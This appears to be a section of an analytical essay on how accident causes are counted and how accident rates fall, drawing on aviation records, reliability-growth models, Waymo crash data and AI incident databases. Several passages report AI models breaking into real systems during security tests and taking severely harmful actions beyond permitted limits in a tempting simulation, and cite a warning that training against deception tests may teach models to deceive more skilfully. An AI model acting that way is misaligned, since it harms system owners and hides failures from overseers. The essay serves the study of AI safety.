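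Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, also report that machines improved faster than people. Over about forty years, accidents due solely to mechanical failure had fallen markedly, while those due at least partly to human error had fallen much more slowly. Under these definitions, an accident with both mechanical and human causes counts only as human error. Doe's crash would therefore count as human error, although it began with a broken engine. As investigators learned to look for human error, they would have found it in more accidents and moved those accidents out of the "solely mechanical" category, even if engines had stayed the same. Some of the apparent improvement in machines may therefore reflect a change in what investigators noticed. The counts don't suggest, however, that pilots started making more mistakes.

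A longer series fits the three ages badly. *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (Weener, 1992) covers large commercial jets from 1959 to 1990. Investigators named the flight crew as the primary cause of 70% to 77% of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft, and this share stayed fairly constant for thirty years. Later generations of jets were much safer than the first, so accidents caused by crews must have become rarer at about the same pace as the others. If the three ages applied, the technical share should have fallen as jets matured, since they were a young technology in 1959. This prediction is hard to test, however, because someone first has to decide when a technology is new. Jet makers had inherited decades of experience with other aircraft, as well as the lessons of the Comet, so one could argue that the technical age was already over.

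Weener, a Boeing engineer, also doubted the category. An investigator who may name only one primary cause tends to choose the crew, because the crew had the last chance to prevent the accident. The category does not identify the best remedy, which may be new equipment even when the primary cause is listed as the crew. Investigators usually blamed crews for flying working aircraft into the ground, and American airlines had several such accidents a year until 1975. That year the regulator ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and these accidents stopped for years.

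The result also depends on how many times an investigator asks why. Boeing's *Maintenance Event Decision Aid (MEDA) User's Guide* (2022) describes a mechanic who leaves a spacer off an aircraft's wheel. He was tired because he had slept only five hours after managers asked him to work overtime to cover a staff shortage. An investigator who stops at the mechanic records human error, while one who continues records an organizational cause. Boeing estimates that management controls 80% to 90% of the factors behind such errors and rule violations. By this reckoning, many accidents from the human-factors age belong to the organizational age.

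### Disengagements in California

For AI, the earliest large counts come from self-driving cars. California requires companies to report disengagements, in which the car's software hands control back or the test driver takes over. Banerjee and colleagues analysed these reports in 2018. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reviews their work alongside later studies and attributes more than half of disengagements to system problems, including those with perception, planning and decision-making. In a 2020 study by Boggs and colleagues, the share was 89%, made up of planning (35%), hardware and software (26%), perception (21%) and control (7%).

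These results may support the technical-age argument less strongly than they appear to, because the percentages don't show how many disengagements came from trained components. Companies generally use trained components for perception and often for planning, but planning can also follow hand-written rules, as it did in Uber's car.

The reports are also much better at revealing technical causes than organizational ones. Suppose the Uber car had been in California, and Vasquez had looked up in time to brake. Uber would have reported a disengagement, probably as a problem with perception or planning. It would have had no reason to add that it had recently removed the second operator. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the reports contain only very basic information about each event, and companies may differ in what they report. A count of disengagements can show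 which parts of the software had problems, but it can hardly show whether managers could have prevented an accident.

### Collections of AI incidents

Other researchers count causes in public collections of AI incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which takes its cases largely from news articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the database's founders modelled it on aviation incident reporting, and argues that this design encourages users to look for technical causes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research* (2025) describes an early count from the database, in which researchers judged 72 of 126 incidents (57%) to be reliability problems. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorted all the incidents the database held in January 2025 by type of failure.

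Later studies cover narrower subjects. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied systems that produce text, pictures, sound or video. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied incidents involving children. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers AI agents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used an AI service's internal records of faults in the systems that run models for customers.

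Coders are the people who assign each incident to a category. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance alone would give 40%, *κ* is 0.67. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80.

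| Study | Incidents | Agreement on causes |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | alpha of 0.67, on a sample of 150 |
| *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* | 874 | kappa of 0.71, on a first batch |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Two coders discussed and settled every disagreement |
| *The Agent Incident Registry* | 487 | Not reported |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 156 | kappa of 0.89, on a sample of 31 |

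The study with internal records had the highest agreement between coders, but their task was easier because they chose among only four categories, such as infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. Good agreement also doesn't show that the categories are the right ones, since two investigators will agree if both trace an accident back to the mechanic and look no further.

Jiao and colleagues give the clearest split between technical and organizational causes. They assigned 59% of the incidents to human, organizational and deployment failures, 22% to misuse, 15% to model behaviour or technical failure, and 4% to the handling of private data. Li and colleagues also found that most incidents came from how people used the systems. If these shares describe AI accidents in general, they seriously weaken the technical-age argument.

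But the shares depend heavily on definitions. The largest category in the study of children, with 398 incidents, is the violation of contextual norms. One example is a chatbot in Snap's messaging app that discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count such violations as deployment failures. An engineer could equally call the Snap case a technical failure, because the company wanted a model that avoids such topics with children and nobody knows how to specify one fully. Li and colleagues took a very similar category, failure to comply with contextual norms, and another for invented facts, from a list of engineering failures. If Jiao and colleagues had classed all 398 incidents as technical, the technical share would have risen from 15% to 45%, and the share of human, organizational and deployment failures would have fallen from 59% to 29%.

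Recording only one primary cause per incident creates the same problem as in aviation, sometimes in the opposite direction. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues recorded this as a technical failure because the detector's mistake was the most direct cause. But they also write that the mistake was ordinary, and that the harm was severe because nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. The case looks organizational under the counterfactual test, since requiring a person to check the picture would have taken very little effort.

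### Finding what the model says to look for

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compares the accident models, contributing factors and investigation steps in eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight manuals used what the paper calls complex linear models, in which causes combine along chains that lead to the accident. The factors were generally people, technology, organization and information. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their accident model, and that these causes then typically become specific problems to fix. The study covers instructions rather than completed investigations, so it can't show how many findings would change if investigators used a different manual.

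AI researchers' coding schemes work in the same way. Li and colleagues started from a list of engineering failures that did not fit many of their incidents. They added categories for how AI was used, and then found that most incidents involved use. The change was sensible, but coders using the original list would have had to attribute a much larger share of the same 499 incidents to technical failures.

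Coders also depend on what reporters can find out. A reporter can often learn who used an AI system, where, and against which rule, but seldom what was in the training data or who overruled an engineer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a model that became biased because of the instructions its developer gave to the people rating its answers. Nobody could identify that cause from a news article. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine any system's components because they had only public information.

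Missing information can skew the counts even if every coder is careful. Suppose model faults cause 50 of 100 accidents, and misuse or an unsuitable setting causes the other 50. Reporters discover the cause of 10 of the accidents due to model faults and 40 of the others. If coders leave out accidents without a known cause, they will attribute 20% of the rest to the technology and 80% to people, although the true split is even. Internal management decisions are as hard for reporters to discover as model faults, so such counts may understate organizational causes too.

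Jiao and colleagues included only incidents with enough detail to assign a failure mode, and gave each one a primary cause. NACA's 1928 form had a category for "undetermined and doubtful" causes, which let readers see how much the analysts didn't know.

Even a company's own account can be a poor basis for coding the causes of an incident. A coder using Anthropic's first report on its models' break-ins would have recorded an organizational cause, while one using its later assessment would also have had to record faults in the models.

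### What a fair count would require

A fair count would start with a list of accidents that doesn't depend on which ones journalists noticed. Mandatory reporting could supply such a list. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though it won't cover every kind of accident. For each case, investigators would need training records, test results, internal messages and the ability to rerun the original model.

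Coders would then record every cause they could establish and mark the rest as unknown. They would also apply the counterfactual test to each accident and write down their reasoning. Some coders should be engineers and others specialists in organizations, and they should work separately. The study should report how well they agreed on the technical and organizational totals as well as on the detailed categories. To test whether the technical share falls as AI matures, the coders would have to apply the same definitions to early and late accidents, and the study would have to report the number of accidents per use alongside the shares.

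The sample could be much smaller than 1,331. In a random sample of 100 accidents, a technical share of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But each accident would need an investigation at least as thorough as the one into the Uber crash, which took the NTSB twenty months and still left the role of the trained classifier unclear.

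## Accident rates over time and what they predict for AI

An accident rate is the number of accidents per flight, mile or task. It can show whether accidents are becoming rarer, which the share of accidents attributed to each cause can't. It also allows a more direct test of the idea that each technology goes through its own technical age. If engineers are still learning how a new machine fails, its accident rate should fall quickly at first and then level off. Jet airliners have one of the longest records for testing this pattern.

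### Four generations of airliners

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations by their technology.

| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed or written off per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots | 1.11 | 3.24 |
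| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the pilot within the aircraft's limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

These are ten-year averages. The ten years ended in 2025 for the third and fourth generations, and for the first two when the aircraft became too rare for Airbus to keep calculating a rate. The last column makes old aircraft look somewhat worse than they were, because owners write off a cheap old aircraft after damage they would have repaired on a new one.

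The fatal accident rate fell by a factor of about 60 between the first and fourth generations of jets, but airports, training and air traffic control also changed in that time. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both rates cover the same decade, and these rates differ by a factor of 3.5. This comparison is still imperfect because different airlines fly the two generations. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists two fatal accidents in 2025 involving third-generation cargo aircraft that were 32 and 34 years old.

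Accident rates also fell within generations of aircraft. Boeing describes dramatic improvements in the first decade of the jet age, and only first-generation jets were flying for about half of that decade. According to Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, Airbus said in its analysis of accidents up to 2013 that fourth-generation aircraft had half the fatal accident rate of third-generation aircraft. The gap has since grown, perhaps because fourth-generation aircraft kept improving or because third-generation aircraft passed to less careful operators as they aged.

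A new aircraft model can have a higher accident rate than the one before it. Boeing counts accidents that destroyed an aircraft and killed at least one person, on board or outside. The original 737 had 0.87 of these per million departures over all its years in service, the second series 0.27 and the third 0.08. The newest series, the 737 MAX, has a rate of 0.27. That rate comes from only two accidents, the crashes of 2018 and 2019, which followed from a badly chosen requirement for new software. Earlier 737s did not have this fault, and Boeing's decades of experience with them had not prepared it for the problem.

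Both companies leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus' count of fatal accidents for the year from three to four.

### Better aircraft or better airlines

Airbus credits much of the improvement to particular inventions. The third generation of aircraft introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of accidents in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower than the second generation's. In the fourth generation, computers began to prevent dangerous manoeuvres, and the rate of accidents in which the crew loses control in flight was 91% lower than in the third. Airbus sells aircraft with these features, so it has an interest in crediting them, but it also credits regulation, training and safety culture.

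The differences between kinds of accident give some independent support to the technical explanation. Loss-of-control accidents fell by 91%, but accidents in which an aircraft runs off the runway fell by only 60%. If the fourth generation were safer only because better airlines fly it, all kinds of accident should have fallen by about the same proportion. If better airlines and newer aircraft account for the whole 60% fall, they would have left 40% of loss-of-control accidents, and something else must have removed more than three-quarters of those to bring the figure down to 9%. The calculation is rough because each percentage is based on few accidents, but it suggests that the computers made a large difference.

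However, these computers mainly protect against mistakes by pilots. Airbus attributes only 5% of fatal accidents since 2005 primarily to a failed system or component. New technology can therefore lower an accident rate even when people or organizations cause most of the accidents. Technical improvements can also depend on organizations. A regulator's order put systems that warn pilots of nearby ground into American airliners in 1975, so the improvement that followed came from both an invention and a rule.

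FlightGlobal reports that an earlier Boeing summary found high accident rates in Africa. Airlines there buy from the same few manufacturers as everyone else, so aircraft design is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Older fleets, maintenance, airports and weaker regulation probably explain much of it.

### The Duane model

In 1964 an engineer named Duane noticed a pattern in tests of aircraft accessories. Engineers would test a machine, find out why it had failed, change the design and test it again. The early changes helped most, because the commonest faults tend to appear first. Duane's finding is usually written as

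*n*(*t*)/*t* = *K* *t*^(−*α*),

where *n*(*t*) is the number of failures up to time *t*, *K* is a constant that depends on how unreliable the machine was at the start, and *α* measures how fast it improves. The left side is the cumulative failure rate, the average over all experience so far. According to Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, *α* is usually between 0.2 and 0.6.

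If *α* is 0.4, ten times as much experience reduces the cumulative failure rate to about 40% of its earlier value (10^(−0.4)), and a hundred times as much reduces it to about 16%. The machine's current failure rate is (1 − *α*) times the cumulative rate, or 60% of it in this case. It is lower because the cumulative rate still includes the early period, when failures were more frequent.

The curve looks different if a company keeps replacing its product. Suppose a driverless car has ten serious failures in its first million miles, and *α* is 0.4. If the company keeps the same design for 100 million miles, the car will have about 158 failures in all. If it brings out a new design every 10 million miles and learns nothing from the old ones, each design will have about 40 failures, for a total of about 400. With a new design every million miles, the total will be 1,000.

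Real companies do learn something from their old products. If each of the ten designs starts with a failure rate 30% below its predecessor's starting rate, the total is about 129, which is better than keeping one design throughout. In this example, replacement lowers the total once each new design's starting failure rate is roughly a quarter below the previous one's. New airliners comfortably met that kind of threshold on average, though the 737 MAX did not.

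A National Academies panel reviewed reliability-growth models for the American defence department and did not support using them for forecasts unless somebody had thoroughly validated them. It expected validation to show that the models could not predict beyond the very near future. The models assume that nothing changes between tests except the repairs. If engineers fix a machine in the cold and then test it in the heat, it may seem to get worse. New functions can also make a system less reliable, and the panel thought that a major redesign amounts to starting a new programme of reliability growth.

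Jones, an engineer at NASA, objects that reliability usually stops improving because some failures are too rare to find or impossible to correct. He therefore adds a constant *c* to the formula, making the failure rate *at*^(−*b*) + *c*. More experience shrinks the first term, but the failure rate never drops below *c*.

Small samples are another problem. In an example from NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a machine fails ten times in 1,500 hours, with half of the failures in the first 400. The machine is clearly improving, and by the end it runs for an estimated 310 hours between failures, but the 80% confidence interval is 158 to 549 hours. Companies hope to have far fewer than ten serious accidents with any one AI model, so they could estimate the change in its accident rate even less precisely.

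### Long runs without an accident

After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The same arithmetic makes it impractical to show by testing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours.

The 737 MAX shows how little a period without crashes can prove. The type has made about 7.4 million departures, judging from Boeing's figures. If seven million of them came after the second crash, with no further accident of that kind, the current rate of such accidents is probably below 0.43 per million departures. That limit is still about five times the rate of the MAX's predecessor, the third series. The repaired MAX may well be as safe as the third series, but its record can't establish that yet.

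The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use and that the machine stays the same. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one security test in 23,500. A tester who had run 3,000 of these tests would most likely have seen no break-in and could have claimed a rate below one in 1,000. That claim would have been correct on average, but in the later simulation, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, one of the models usually took a severely harmful action.

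To predict rare failures from a small number of tests, researchers have to assume something about how the failures are distributed. They might assume, for instance, that a model's near misses become serious failures at a steady rate. The prediction is only as good as that assumption, and checking the assumption takes the large number of trials they were trying to avoid.

### Waymo's crash record

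Waymo's driverless taxis have the best accident statistics of any AI system that can easily kill someone. The most recent full peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Human Progress's summary of the paper, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections.

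An earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues and three later updates from Waymo allow a rough comparison over time. The latest update uses data from five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes with any injury | Reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 85% | not given |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 94% |
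| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

The advantage over human drivers is large, but the column for all injuries shows no sign of a learning curve. With an *α* of 0.4, the crash rate should have fallen from 18% of the human rate at 170 million miles to about 15% by 271 million. The first row is a poor starting point because its rate of 0.41 injury crashes per million miles is based on only about three crashes.

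Waymo may still be learning despite this. Its figures include crashes that were someone else's fault, and software changes can't prevent all of them. These crashes are like Jones's constant *c*. Waymo has also expanded into new places, including Atlanta, where its cars may meet unfamiliar situations.

The trend in serious crashes seems more hopeful, but there have been very few of them. Waymo gives a human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a 95% reduction over 271 million miles leaves about three. If the benchmark was similar at 170 million miles, the 92% reduction at that point also left about three. The percentage may therefore have improved because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a serious crash. Even if the crash rate had not changed, that would happen by chance about one time in six.

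Fatal crashes are rarer still, at roughly one per 100 million miles for American drivers. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be confident that its cars do better. Waymo's 271 million miles would not quite be enough, even without a fatal crash.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies must report even minor ones. IIHS researchers therefore removed duplicates and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate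 of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars, since the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. A comparison with people driving new cars would help settle this. Infobae also mentions 797 reported Waymo crashes in six months. That count includes any physical contact, and IIHS judged that only 22% of the crashes in its own sample were serious enough to report to the police. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't apply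 to driving in general.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, Infobae reports. One example is Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. Waymo reported no collisions from these incidents, so they don't appear in the injury statistics. A parent could reasonably worry about this fault even though the 82% figure doesn't reflect it.

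The software release behind those violations also shows, on a small scale, how experience can be lost, because it disrupted a feature that had caused no such problem before. At the 170-million-mile update, Waymo gave its pace as about four million miles a week. At that pace, a release used for three months covers about 50 million miles. The 271 million miles were therefore driven by a long series of releases, each in effect a different driver.

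Waymo complicates the argument from missing specifications. Nobody can fully specify how its cars should recognise a pedestrian, yet they injure people at a far lower rate than human drivers do. A trained component can evidently be part of a safe system when the car drives on mapped roads and has several kinds of sensor and remote help. But the injury rates don't show whether the remaining crashes come mainly from the trained components, so they don't refute premise three of the technical-age argument, which is about the source of accidents.

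### Language models and the unit of exposure

An accident rate needs a unit of exposure, a measure of how much opportunity for accidents there has been. Aviation mostly uses flights instead of hours because the danger is concentrated at the beginning and end of a flight. Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* quotes Boeing as finding that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with other measures of use.

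Nobody has settled on an equivalent unit for measuring the accident rates of language models. Suppose a model has a billion conversations, a million of which are about doses of medicine, and it gives dangerous advice in 100 of those. That is one failure in ten million conversations, but one in 10,000 conversations about doses. The first rate would fall if more people used the model for harmless tasks such as writing poems, even if its advice about doses became no safer. For an agent, a better unit might be each action that affects something outside the company's control, such as a payment or a command sent to another organization's computer.

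No AI company appears to publish a rate of real harm per unit of use that covers several versions of a language model. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer observes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure records, while AI companies have benchmarks. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI.)

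Anthropic's simulation comes closest to an accident rate over time. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and newer models did so in about 30%. That is an improvement, but researchers built the simulated situation to tempt the models, so nobody can convert the 30% into an accident rate without knowing how often such situations occur in ordinary use.

A count of failures also includes only the ones that people notice, and the earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed went unnoticed for about three months. The MIRI article distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre, from hidden ones, like a flat spare that the driver discovers only when she needs it. It warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn evident failures into hidden ones. The measured failure rate would then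 fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

Developers also replace language models quickly. By the time Anthropic published its later assessment of the break-ins, it already had newer models to test. An airliner type may fly for forty years, long enough for rare faults to appear and for engineers to correct them. A language model may be out of use before its rarest failures have happened, and its successor can have different ones.

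Some experience carries over from one model to the next. A test for school buses works on next year's software even if nobody understands either version, and monitors, incident records and payment limits also remain useful. Confidence in the old model's behaviour carries over less easily. In the experiment with 50 copies of an image classifier, models that scored the same on the ordinary test performed very differently in unusual conditions. So the Duane curve probably restarts partway up with each new model. Companies could measure how far up by running every old incident against every new model, and they could publish the results.

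### What each position predicts

Both explanations of AI accidents predict that accident rates will fall as people gain experience, so a falling curve doesn't show which is right. The Duane formula doesn't help, because it describes the pattern without explaining it. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* says that there is no underlying theory from which engineers could work out the formula's values in advance. Better designs, better training, stricter regulators or the departure of the worst companies could all produce the same curve. When the worst companies leave, an industry's average improves even if nobody else changes anything.

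Airbus prints a version of the three ages along its graph of accident rates, with technical factors first, human factors from the 1970s and organizational factors from the 1990s. Rates fall most steeply in the technical period. This fits the life cycle, but the first jet crews and airlines were also gaining experience in those years, and we can't tell from the graph how much of the fall came from their learning and how much from the engineers'.

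The positions do differ on what accident rates should depend on. If poorly understood models are the main problem, rates should depend mostly on which model people use. They should jump when a developer replaces the model, even if the staff and rules stay the same, and careful companies should have only slightly lower rates than careless ones using the same model. If organizations are the main problem, companies using the same model should have very different rates. A company's rate should also rise when it cuts supervision or rushes its releases, and fall when it reverses those decisions, even if the model stays the same.

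Language models offer an unusual chance to check this because thousands of organizations use the same ones. For example, two hospitals might use a model to draft letters to patients. The invented figures below give the number of dangerous mistakes that reach a patient per 100,000 letters.

| | Doctors check every letter | Doctors sign most letters unread |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 40 |
| Newer model | 8 | 32 |

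Here the rate differs by a factor of four between hospitals, while the new model reduces it by only a fifth, which would favour the organizational explanation. If the 8 and the 40 were swapped, most of the variation would be between models. A real study would need many hospitals, because the careful ones might also choose safer tasks. It could use the days when a developer replaces a model for all its customers at once, since a change that appears overnight in every hospital is unlikely to come from the hospitals.

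The kinds of accident that become rarer are another clue to what made a system safer, as with loss of control in airliners. If a car company adds thousands of night pictures to its detector's training data, accidents caused by missed detections at night should become rarer, and other accidents should stay about as common. If the company gives its safety staff the power to stop a release, several unrelated kinds of accident should become rarer together.

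These comparisons could not settle every case. The school-bus violations began after a software change, so they would look technical on a graph, but a test before the release might have caught them. Accident rates can show what an accident depended on, but judging whether managers had a reason to prevent it still requires the counterfactual test.

To fill in a table like the one for hospitals, researchers would need a count of uses and incident reports that name the model version and the organization using it. US rules for driverless cars require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that were serious enough to report to the police, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.
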